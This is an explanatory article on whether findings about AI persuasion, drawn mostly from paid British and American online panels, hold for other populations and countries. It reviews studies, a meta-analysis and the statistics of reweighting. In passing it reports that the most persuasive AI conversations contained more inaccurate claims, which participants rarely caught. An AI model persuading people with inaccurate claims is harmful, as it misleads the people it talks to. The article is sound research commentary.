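# Do AI persuasion findings hold beyond English-speaking online survey panels?

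## How AI persuasion is measured, and on whom

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A campaign, a charity or a government can instruct such a model to argue for a policy or a candidate in thousands of conversations at once. Researchers at universities, AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, have run experiments to measure how much such conversations persuade people.

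Most of the people in those experiments were adults in the United States or Britain who take online surveys for money. Even an otherwise sound experiment can leave open whether people outside that group would respond the same way, because researchers assign participants to conditions at random but don't recruit them at random.

### The standard experiment

A participant opens a web page, reads a statement on a political issue and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. They then exchange messages for perhaps ten minutes with a model that the researchers have told to argue for one side. Afterward, they rate their agreement with the statement again on the same scale.

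The change between a participant's first and final ratings is a poor measure of persuasion on its own. People give slightly different answers to the same question ten minutes apart, and some reconsider because the survey made them think about it. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a comparison group, which typically chats with an AI about something neutral. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If the group that heard the arguments averages 58 and the comparison group averages 49, the effect is nine points on the 100-point scale. Many papers report this as nine "percentage points", which can be misread as nine people in a hundred changing sides. An average effect of nine points can come from everyone moving nine points, or from one person in five moving 45 and the rest not moving.

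In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated one of ten British policy proposals and then typed back and forth with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. The comparison group talked to ChatGPT-4o about a non-political subject. Across the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinion 13.9 points further than the neutral chat did. The neutral chat gave the comparison group the same novelty of talking to a machine, so the main difference between it and the AI-persuasion group was the arguments. The researchers also adjusted for each person's opening rating, which removes much of the noise from differences in starting opinion.

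Random assignment lets researchers treat a difference between groups as an effect of the conversation. When chance alone decides who hears the arguments, the two groups are similar on average in age, party, stubbornness and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. A gap between them at the end must then come from the conversation or from chance, and chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The main threat is uneven dropout. If annoyed participants quit the persuasion group before the final rating, those who remain will look more persuadable than the full group was.

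A randomised experiment allows a fair comparison among the people who took part, but it doesn't correct for how they came to take part. For example, if half of a country's people move 12 points after a conversation with an AI and the other half move 4, the national average is 8. If three quarters of a survey panel belong to the more movable group, a randomised experiment on that panel will give 10. A larger sample from the same panel will still give 10, only more precisely.

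The measured effect also depends on timing. Most experiments take the final rating minutes after the conversation, when the effect is largest, so headline figures usually describe persuasion at the end of the chat. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their three experiments on attitudes, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still distinguishable from zero.

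### What "representative" means

Researchers usually recruit from opt-in panels such as Prolific, Lucid and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose members have signed up to take surveys for pay. Members choose which studies to take, so participants have already decided to join the panel and to take the particular study before researchers randomly assign them.

A probability sample is instead drawn at random from a list that covers nearly everybody, such as a register of postal addresses, so that each person on it has a known chance of being invited. Many will refuse, but the list includes people who would never think of joining a survey website, and some of them answer. The method is slow and expensive, and experimenters who need thousands of ten-minute conversations can rarely afford it.

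A common compromise is a quota sample, which the platform draws from an opt-in panel to match the population on a few traits. Many papers call these samples "representative", and so does Prolific, which offers them under that name for two countries, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its standard version matches the national population on age, sex and ethnicity. A political version uses party instead of ethnicity, and a regional version uses place of residence.

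Prolific divides the sample into fifty cells by combining five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups. It gives each cell one place and allocates the rest in proportion to census figures. It tells customers that it then fills the places mainly on a first-come, first-served basis. If any are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can remove their age limits. The top age bracket is 55 and over, so a sample can meet its quota of older people with participants in their late fifties and hardly anyone over 75. There are no quotas for education or income.

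Prolific acknowledges a larger limit, that everyone in such a sample is a Prolific user. Quotas set the proportion of participants in each demographic group, but the 60-year-olds, for example, are still people who sign up for paid online studies. They may differ from neighbours of the same age, sex and ethnicity in ways that affect persuasion, such as using AI more heavily.

Researchers often narrow the pool further. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues required fluent English and excluded anyone who failed an engagement screening task. These requirements make sense because a participant who types one word per message produces no conversation to study, but they limit the sample to people who are willing and able to argue in writing with a stranger. The researchers acknowledge that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

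### The largest study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. It reports three experiments, run from December 2024 to May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, all recruited through Prolific. The experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They followed the usual format, in which participants gave a rating from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns, and then gave the same rating again. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

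Averaged over all conditions, talking to a model moved people 9.4 points towards the side it argued for. Among models used as their developers released them, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive, at 11.8 points. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. About two fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

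The study mainly examined what makes a model more persuasive, and found that information mattered most. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. A model told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Extra training aimed at persuasion also helped, especially for open-weight models, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. In the conversations where Hackenburg and colleagues expected these factors combined to work best, the effect reached 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. A fact-checking model rated 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

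With this many conversations, chance is unlikely to explain the results. Dropout after assignment was also low, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent. Because it differed somewhat between conditions, the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that no one who dropped out had changed their views, and the main results held.

The study's 76,977 participants came from 42,357 separate Prolific accounts, because many people returned for a later experiment. Prolific's advertising pages for researchers give its worldwide membership but not its British membership. Prolific's *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes* lists more than 300,000 people in over 38 countries, while its *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down* lists more than 200,000 active members. The study's British participants equal one in seven of the higher figure, and their share of Prolific's British members must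 be a good deal larger. These comparisons are rough, because people join and leave over five months and the membership figures are round numbers from advertising pages.

The largest AI persuasion study may have surveyed a large share of Prolific's UK panel rather than a representative sample of the country. It was also too large to use Prolific's own quota samples. Prolific currently caps its standard representative sample for the UK at 5,000 people and its regional one at 9,000, and the smallest of the study's three experiments had 19,812 participants. Researchers who want to test many models on many issues and get precise estimates have to recruit whoever is available.

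Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their convenience sample did not represent the UK population, but they doubt that this matters much. When they weighted their key analyses to match the census on age, sex and education, the results barely changed. That is reassuring about those traits but less so about others, because weighting can make an older panel member count for more without supplying the views of older people who would never join a panel. They also cite research predating current chatbots, in which effects measured on paid online workers correlated strongly with effects in national samples. They take this to mean that the ranking of persuasion techniques probably carries over, even if the absolute effect sizes do not.

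### A few panels, mostly in two countries

Researchers relied heavily on the same pools of people before they began studying AI persuasion. The estimate in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Stewart, 2019) covers 2012 to 2017. A platform with hundreds of thousands of members is an improvement, but the newer experiments use up participants quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues gathered 16,088 conversations from 4,055 people, or about four each, in their three experiments on attitudes, and report that they recruited as many people as the Prolific pool, their timetable and their budget allowed.

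The literature as a whole is narrow. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel searched five databases up to May 2025 and found 112 distinct records, but only seven studies met their criteria. They pooled the results of those studies, which had 12 effect estimates and 17,422 participants in total, into one estimate.

Every study in the meta-analysis compared text or conversation from an AI with text or conversation from a person. The average difference in persuasion was 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is no detectable difference. Both could still have persuaded people a great deal, because the meta-analysis did not compare AI with no persuasion at all, as the *Science* study did to get its 9.4 points.

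That average covers systems from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and newer models have since exceeded it. In the 2026 experiments, the AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The results comparing AI with human persuaders therefore changed within about a year, but the people being persuaded still came from Prolific.

The results vary widely around the average of 0.02. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. A statistical model that combined the type of AI, the format of the conversation and the subject matter accounted for most of the spread. But they fitted five coefficients and a baseline to only 12 estimates, and they warn that such a model may be fitting noise.

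The meta-analysis did not test country as an explanation, and its data would hardly have allowed it. Participants came mainly from English-speaking countries, predominantly the United States. Five of the seven studies, with 12,061 of the 17,422 participants, recruited through Prolific, one through Lucid and one through Mechanical Turk. None used a probability sample. Reanalyzing these seven studies could not show whether people in Brazil or Indonesia respond more or less strongly to an AI's arguments than Americans do. The search covered only papers in English, which may have narrowed the evidence further.

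Election experiments in Canada and Poland have since slightly widened the range of countries studied. Hölbling and colleagues list the reliance on American and other Western convenience panels as a limitation and advise caution about applying the findings elsewhere. However, they do not include wider samples among their three directions for future research, which are personalisation, longer and more realistic studies, and the psychology of how the persuasion works.

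## Four views on how far the results carry

Researchers disagree about how much this narrow recruitment matters. Some expect the results to hold for almost anyone who reads the AI's arguments. Others expect them to vary by country. A third group suspects that people who join survey panels are unusual wherever they live. A fourth thinks that the choice of participants matters less than the fact that researchers paid them to have the conversation. Several of the people named below have argued for more than one view.

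### The results carry

The case for expecting similar results elsewhere is based on how AI persuades. The large British study had already linked persuasion to the number of checkable claims in a conversation. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this link by limiting the AI to messages as short and slow as a human debater's. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the best-prepared debaters. Across 13 sets of conversations, some with AI persuaders and some with human ones, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average effect.

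If AI persuades mainly through facts, it should persuade anyone who understands the facts, doesn't already know them and is willing to consider them. Those conditions aren't specific to Britain or to Prolific. A persuader who relied on jokes, local references or a shared background would have more trouble abroad. Tailoring the argument to the individual also added little in the British study, which suggests that the same facts persuade many kinds of people.

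Comparisons within the panel support the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping subgroups by demographic, political and psychological traits, and the AI clearly beat the human persuaders in 45 of them. Of the 14 traits they tested, only participants' prior opinion and knowledge of the issue changed the size of the AI's lead. However, if a group is easier for both humans and AI to persuade, the lead can stay the same, so a stable lead doesn't show that the AI's own effect is stable. All 49 subgroups also came from one panel.

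AI has also moved opinion in each country where researchers have so far tried it on voters. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) discussed the British study alongside election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which factual information was again among the best predictors of success. They concluded that chatbots can, or at least might be able to, change political opinions in many settings.

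The weak point is that nobody knows why more claims persuade more people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining it. The last possibility depends on how much the listener trusts the speaker, which could easily vary between populations. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants could barely tell which claims were inaccurate. So making many claims may work best on people who accept them without question, and such people may be more common in some places than in others.

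### The country changes the result

Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan of the University of British Columbia made the general argument for doubt in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010). They noted that 96 per cent of participants in studies published in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12 per cent of the world's population. They called these societies WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Psychologists had routinely presented results from these societies as facts about human beings.

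Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan then collected studies comparing such people with others. The groups often differed, and the Western participants were often at one end of the range. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal in length. American students were the most strongly fooled of the groups compared, and San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled at all. If populations differ in how they judge the length of a line, researchers can't assume that they respond alike to a political argument. They also reported that people in Western societies conform less to a group's judgement than people elsewhere, a finding more closely related to persuasion.

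The paper lists some findings that do seem to hold across societies, but it argues that a researcher who has studied only one population can't tell whether their own finding is one of them.

Results may also fail to carry over for reasons specific to persuasion, such as party loyalty. Where people have voted the same way for decades and their party has a position on every issue, they have a reply ready for most arguments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, expect AI to persuade people less on polarised issues and in prominent elections than on subjects that get little attention.

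Media saturation works in a similar way. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, stresses how many messages compete for attention, and adds in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that people are generally sceptical of political messages. If chatbots persuade by giving people facts, they will also have less effect on a voter who has heard both sides for a year, because little in a chatbot's 37 claims will be new. Hackenburg and colleagues found slight evidence of this within Britain, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

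Both reasons suggest that the effects found in American studies may be unusually small. American voters have strong party loyalties and are exposed to very expensive campaigns, so AI might change people's views more in countries with newer parties and less political advertising. Someone who thinks the country matters therefore has no particular reason to expect AI to be less persuasive abroad.

Trust in AI is harder to predict. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Making an AI more humanlike had different effects on trust and engagement in different countries. With about 100 people per version of the AI in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large national effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*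 (2026) is a Google DeepMind study run in the United States, Britain and India. In it, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues warn that findings on manipulation from one place do not necessarily hold in another.

The message can also vary by country. A model was probably trained on far more text about British railways than about Zambian fuel subsidies, and on more English than Bemba. If it can offer fewer facts, it may persuade less, even where the audience is just as open to facts.

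### Panel members are unusual

A Londoner on Prolific may differ more from her neighbours than from a panel member in Toronto. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from participants who know AI well may not transfer to people with less experience of it. It doesn't settle whether those results would overstate or understate the effect on less experienced people, and there are good arguments for both.

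Panel members could be harder to persuade than other people. Those who use chatbots every day have seen them make confident mistakes, and those who take many surveys may recognise a persuasion experiment. Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) suggests another possible reason. In his experiments, an AI tried to change people's minds while either posing as a person or presenting itself as an AI. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't be persuaded, which makes arguing with it unsatisfying. Arguing strengthens people's opinions by making them think up reasons for their own side, so those who argued less were easier to persuade. When he told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and the advantage of being labelled an AI shrank. Heavy users have often seen a chatbot back down at the first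 objection. If that teaches them that it can be persuaded, they should argue more than newcomers and be harder to persuade.

Researchers disagree about how much these beliefs matter. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that argued about immigration with Americans on Prolific, introducing itself to some as a human and to others as an AI. The label made no detectable difference to how much participants changed their views.

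The opposite argument is that panel members are too easy to persuade. They are paid to read carefully and follow instructions, and researchers can refuse to pay for careless work. Those who choose a study about talking to an AI may also like and trust AI more than most people do. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts from their Prolific participants with transcripts from people they recruited through ads on Meta's platforms. They judged the Prolific participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than the typical American, and warned that their estimates might be too high as a result. Transcripts are better evidence of willingness to engage than of persuadability, since people can engage in a conversation without changing their opinion.

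Participants might also report a change of mind that never happened, out of politeness to the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that effects lasting for months are hard to explain that way. The small effect that remained in their follow-up suggests that some of the persuasion was real, but we can't tell from it how much of the original effect was real.

Both arguments could be right, each about a different trait. Panelists' familiarity with AI might lower the effect while their diligence raises it, and a panel might then give roughly the right average by luck.

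### The setting matters more than the people

Chen and colleagues, including the Yale political scientist Joshua Kalla, think the main problem is that paid experiments guarantee that participants receive the message. They draw on the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 account of public opinion, in which a message must first reach a person, who can then accept or reject it. Paid experiments measure only the second step.

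Whether people have the conversation at all could matter more than any difference between the participants and other people. Suppose a conversation raises support for a policy by five percentage points, but only one in a hundred people offered the conversation have it. Support among everyone offered it then rises by 0.05 percentage points. If panel members are twice as persuadable as other people, an estimate based on them is too high by a factor of two, while ignoring how few people have the conversation makes it too high by a factor of a hundred. A rate of one in a hundred is realistic, since when Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot conversation on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for it, fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the advertisement sent even two messages.

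Chen and colleagues also estimated that winning a vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, against $100 with video advertisements. The cheapest method was to recruit on Prolific, but Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. The comparison also favoured the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1 per cent of the effect of advertisements measured in a survey would survive in real life, the lowest guess among 12 experts, but that all of the chatbot's effect would. With the experts' median guess of 14 per cent, advertisements would cost about $7 a vote.

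Velez, Kalla and colleagues, who ran an eight-week field experiment on the question, argue that paid experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. They add that such experiments might also understate it, because in ordinary life people talk repeatedly to a chatbot they know and may trust, while a survey gives them one conversation with an unfamiliar one.

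Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of news audiences. He accepts that AI persuades people, mainly with facts, but he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and shifting an opinion they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI's influence, good or bad, for the foreseeable future. In his earlier essay, he adds that people already discount what they hear from politicians and news outlets they dislike, and will probably learn to treat chatbots the same way. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* applies the point about attention to misinformation, which has no effect unless somebody sees it.

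Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's lead over professionals probably doesn't extend to the wider world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot could move a close race by a point and nobody could tell without a comparison group.

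Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran some of the largest experiments, concede much of this. They note that people's exposure to a message varies far more than the message's power to persuade, and that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce without paying participants.

How rare political conversations with chatbots seem depends on whether one counts conversations or people. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But when the AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election, 32 per cent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters, said they had used chatbots to look into political issues. A subject can take up a tiny share of conversations and still come up at least once for millions of people.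 Looking up a party's tax policy is still very different from spending 14 minutes with a chatbot meant to change one's mind.

### Where the views part

Most of these views can be true at once. Facts might persuade people in every country even if few people ever discuss an issue with an AI. Nationality and panel membership might both matter, in which case a Brazilian panel would differ from the British public in two relevant ways. The setting could matter most even if results differ greatly between countries, as long as differences in exposure are larger.

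The real conflict is over size. If facts move nearly everyone by a similar amount, neither nationality nor panel membership should change the effect much, and evidence that they do would count against that view even if AI persuaded people everywhere. Whether AI persuades people elsewhere at all, whether it moves them as far, and whether the effect survives outside a paid study are separate matters. They turn on seven questions:

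1. Under what conditions does an effect measured in one group hold in another?
2. Did AI move American, Canadian and Polish voters by similar amounts? Party loyalty and media saturation would suggest a smaller effect in the United States.
3. When researchers run one experiment in the United States, Britain and India, does the AI's effect differ, or do people in those countries just differ in how readily they change an answer or give money?
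4. Does AI persuade people as well in other languages, and does it supply as many facts in them?
5. Are heavy users of AI easier or harder to persuade than people who rarely touch it?
6. Do long experience of surveys, close attention and answers that participants get an AI to write raise the measured effect or lower it?
7. How far do people move when researchers recruit them outside the panels, or when they use a chatbot for their own purposes?

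## When an effect found in one group holds in another

Prolific's members differ from the British public in many ways, but most of those differences don't affect how well an experiment estimates an effect. A sample biases the estimate only if it differs from the population on a moderator, a trait that makes the effect larger or smaller. If panel members are more likely to own a cat, for example, a study of them still gives the right national figure as long as cat owners respond to an AI's arguments like everyone else.

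The same reasoning applies to political opinion. Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, notes that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are more liberal than Americans as a whole. A poll of these workers would give a wrong estimate of how many Americans support a policy. An experiment on them could still correctly measure how much an argument changes Americans' views, if it changes liberals' and conservatives' views by the same amount.

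### The arithmetic of a skewed sample

Divide the population into types of people, such as frequent AI users and everyone else. The effect in the whole population is then an average in which each type counts according to its size:

*population effect = sum over all types of (share of the population × effect on that type)*

An experiment on a panel also measures an average effect across types of people, but it weights each type by its share of the panel instead of its share of the population. The panel and population averages are equal if the shares are the same or if every type's views change by the same amount.

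In an invented example, frequent AI users make up 80 per cent of a panel but only 35 per cent of the population, and a conversation with an AI shifts their views by 6 points.

| Invented case | Effect on frequent users | Effect on everyone else | Panel average | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else is easier to persuade | 6 | 10 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Everyone else is harder to persuade | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

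The panel's estimate is off by 1.8 points in both cases, but in opposite directions. With two types of people, the error equals the difference between the panel and the population in one type's share, multiplied by the difference between the two types' effects, here 0.45 × 4. Even a badly skewed panel therefore produces only a small error when the two types respond almost alike. The panel's average and the fact that its members use AI heavily aren't enough to tell whether experiments on them overstate or understate AI's persuasive power.

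A researcher who asked participants about their AI use can correct the error by reweighting. She estimates the effect separately for frequent users and for everyone else, then averages the two estimates, weighting each by that group's share of the population. For the table's upper row, this gives 0.35 × 6 + 0.65 × 10 = 8.6, the correct value. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a fifth of the participants now receive nearly two thirds of the weight. A reweighted panel of 1,000 people would give an estimate roughly as precise as one from 440 people sampled in the population's proportions.

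### When reweighting fails

Reweighting works only if researchers have measured every trait that changes the effect and differs between the sample and the population. Coppock points out that if an unmeasured trait affects both how people respond to the treatment and whether they join a panel, reweighting cannot make the panel's result apply to the public. Hackenburg and colleagues' census weights, for example, corrected for differences in AI use only to the extent that AI use correlates with age, sex and education.

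The measured trait must also predict the same response in both groups. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, warns that because traits aren't randomly assigned, a measured trait may only be correlated with the unobserved one that causes the difference. For example, frequent AI users on a panel might resist persuasion because many of them work with software. Students who use a chatbot for homework are also frequent users but might not resist persuasion, and reweighting by AI use would then assign them the wrong effect.

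Standard background traits often fail to account for differences in effects between groups. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used data from two projects in which dozens of laboratories had repeated the same experiments, a total of 680 studies at 65 sites. They predicted the result at one site by adjusting the result from another for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Each prediction was a range that should have contained the actual result 95 per cent of the time, but the ranges contained it less often. Some did worse than ranges that assumed no difference between the sites, because the adjustment made the predictions look more certain than they were. Results also tended to differ more between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites.

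Encouragingly, Jin and colleagues found that the unexplained difference between two sites was usually no larger, on a standardised scale, than the difference in measured traits. A researcher could therefore use the measured differences between two groups to guess how large the unexplained ones might be. But the pattern comes from laboratories that were trying to copy one another, and Jin and colleagues warn that it may not hold when the method of recruitment changes, as it does between a paid panel and the general public.

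Reweighting also can't make up for types of people who are missing from the sample altogether. Statisticians call it "overlap" when every type of person in the population also appears in the sample. Mechanical Turk samples lack overlap for people who struggle with computers. Munger, Luca and colleagues found that everyone recruited there was above a level of digital literacy that many internet users don't reach, and that hardly any were over 65.

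Those missing people can respond differently. In *Accessibility and generalizability*, Munger, Gopal and colleagues repeated two earlier experiments to examine whether the effects of social media depend on age or digital literacy. In one, the effect varied with both traits. They advise against recruiting on Mechanical Turk whenever researchers suspect that an effect might vary with these traits.

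The larger the share of the population a panel misses, the less certain the average effect across the whole population is. Suppose a panel gives a reliable effect of 8 points for the types of people it includes, and the effect on everyone else is between 0 and 16 points. If the missing types make up 10% of the population, the true average is between 7.2 and 8.8 points. If they make up 40%, it is between 4.8 and 11.2 points.

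### Direction and size

An effect can have the same direction in a new population but a quite different size. In the invented panel, frequent users move 6 points towards the AI's side. For the effect on the whole population to disappear, everyone else, who make up most of the public, would have to move more than 3 points the other way. But if everyone else moves half a point towards the AI's side, the panel's average is twice the population's.

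Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that AI persuades people in a new population well before they can estimate by how much. Knowing the direction of the effect may be enough for a psychologist studying whether facts change minds, but an election regulator also needs to know its size to estimate how many votes a chatbot could shift.

Slough and Tyson (2024), in *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication*, show mathematically that comparing the directions of two results tests a different kind of external validity than comparing their sizes. They add that neither comparison means much unless the two studies have essentially the same design. If one experiment uses a longer conversation or a less familiar issue than another, their results may differ for that reason rather than because of the participants.

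### People, places, treatments and outcomes

An experiment can differ from the situation that interests a researcher in more than its participants, and a result might hold under one kind of change but not another. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) uses a scheme from earlier work by Egami and Hartman that separates a change of people from a change of place. The full scheme also covers treatments and outcomes. Going from Prolific to the British public changes the people, while going from Britain to Brazil also changes the place, including its parties and news media. A campaign chatbot that voters can close after one message is a different treatment from a paid nine-minute conversation, and a vote is a different outcome from a rating out of 100.

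A trait counts as a difference between people if it varies among an experiment's participants, and otherwise as a difference between places. A British experiment includes both daily users of AI and people who rarely use it, so it can test whether the effect depends on AI use. But its participants all live under the same electoral system and the same rules on political advertising, so it can't test whether the effect depends on those, however many people take part.

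Testing in more countries helps show where an effect will hold, but progress is slow because countries can differ in several ways at once. Suppose that voters in country A have strong party loyalties and see a lot of political advertising, and that AI moves them 3 points. Voters in country B have weak loyalties and see little advertising, and AI moves them 9 points. Country C has strong loyalties but little advertising. AI should move voters in C by 3 points if party loyalty explains the whole gap between A and B, or by 9 if advertising does. More participants in A and B wouldn't show which explanation is right, because those countries differ in both traits.

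Boyarsky and colleagues show how quickly this problem grows, using experiments on microcredit (small loans to poor households) from seven countries. They tried to predict one country's result from the other six, which provide five independent comparisons. But they had to estimate nine quantities, covering interest rates, loan sizes and methods of promotion, along with their squares and combinations. Larger samples within each country would have made the six results more precise without adding a comparison.

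The researchers could narrow the possibilities only by adding assumptions. The most powerful was that no combination of country traits matters more than any single trait. For Bosnia, this helped to narrow the predicted effect on household revenue to between 37 and 127 units, and the experiment there had found about 80. That range left out sampling error, and when the researchers allowed for it, the range included zero. For Morocco, where the experiment had found almost the same effect, the same assumptions left a range from about −1,650 to 4,760. Morocco's lending conditions were harder to represent using the other six countries.

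Election experiments on AI persuasion in three countries provide only two independent comparisons. Party loyalty, campaign advertising, trust in AI and the amount of local text in a model's training data could each explain a difference between countries, and two comparisons are too few to separate them. Researchers would therefore learn more about the rest of the world from an experiment in a new country than from a bigger one in a country they have already studied.

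### The record of ordinary survey experiments

These problems matter little if people respond to arguments in much the same way. Political scientists have tested this by using Mechanical Turk to repeat experiments first run on national probability samples in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues cite such research to defend their own sample.

Mullinix and colleagues repeated 20 experiments in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.75 between the effects in national samples and those on Mechanical Turk. Coppock repeated 12 studies on Mechanical Turk, three of them also on a new national sample. Across 40 estimated effects, the correlation between the original samples and Mechanical Turk was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original studies, 18 were also significant on Mechanical Turk, all in the same direction. In the three studies with a new national sample,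 the results from that sample had a correlation of 0.96 with the Mechanical Turk results and 0.85 with the original national results.

A correlation measures whether the treatments with large effects in one sample also have large effects in the other. It would be perfect even if every effect on the panel were twice as large as in the national sample. A high correlation is therefore better evidence that the ranking of persuasion techniques carries over than that the effect sizes do.

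Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, pooled 27 pairs of studies from the two earlier projects, with 101,745 responses. They split the participants into 16 overlapping groups, such as women, Republicans and people over 60, and plotted the size of the effects in the national samples against their size on Mechanical Turk for each group. A slope of 1 would mean perfect correspondence. The slopes ran from 0.71 to 1.01, and 15 of the 16 were below 1, which suggests that Mechanical Turk slightly exaggerated effects. However, the range of uncertainty included 1 for every group except conservatives.

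The researchers also compared each group's effect in the national sample with the same group's effect in the panel, study by study, making 393 comparisons. The two samples never showed statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The effects differed significantly in size in 59 cases, or 15 per cent, about three times as many as chance alone would produce.

The match could have arisen because people respond much alike, or because they respond differently in ways unrelated to joining a panel. Coppock and colleagues favour the first explanation. Within each study, the effects on different groups clustered around the study's average. The groups that moved furthest in the national sample also tended not to be the ones that moved furthest on Mechanical Turk, as one would expect if the gaps between groups were mostly noise. If everyone moves equally far, the average effect doesn't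 depend on the shares in the formula, so any sample can be used to estimate it.

The evidence that people respond so uniformly is weaker than the correlations suggest. The treatments in Coppock's replications moved attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. He estimated that his test had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting variation between individuals as large as that average effect, and a 60 per cent chance of detecting variation half as large. Even so, before he corrected for the number of tests, 8 of the 40 comparisons on Mechanical Turk showed signs that people responded differently from one another.

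The match was also poorer where researchers expected people to differ. Krupnikov and Levine (2014) studied such treatments, and Coppock used their data to calculate a correlation of only 0.41 between results from Mechanical Turk and those from samples provided by the polling company YouGov.

Most of the national samples came from the standing panel of GfK, a survey company that recruited members through random telephone numbers or addresses and gave internet access to those who had none. The panel was a much better cross-section of the country than Mechanical Turk, but its members, like Mechanical Turk workers, had agreed to keep answering surveys online. The replications therefore can't show how people who would refuse to join any panel respond.

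### Why conversations with AI may be different

In most of the older experiments, people read a short text that framed an issue or supplied some information, and then answered questions. A conversation with a chatbot takes more effort, because people have to type, read long replies and keep going. Someone who answers in single words gets fewer arguments in return. Education and digital skill could therefore affect how much a conversation persuades someone, even if they made no difference to the effect of a short text. But a chatbot can also explain a point again to someone who missed it, which might make its effects more uniform than those of a fixed text. Experiments with fixed texts can't show which tendency is stronger.

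In the large British study, the conversations designed to be most persuasive moved people who initially disagreed much further than they moved participants on average. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only ten points. Whatever the cause, a panel with unusual opinions can give the wrong average effect for the public. If panel members agree with the AI's side more often than the public does, the experiment will tend to understate that effect.

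The replications also predate modern chatbots (Coppock ran his in 2015), so they provide no evidence on whether experience with AI changes the size of an effect. Panel members and the public may differ more in that experience now than they did then.

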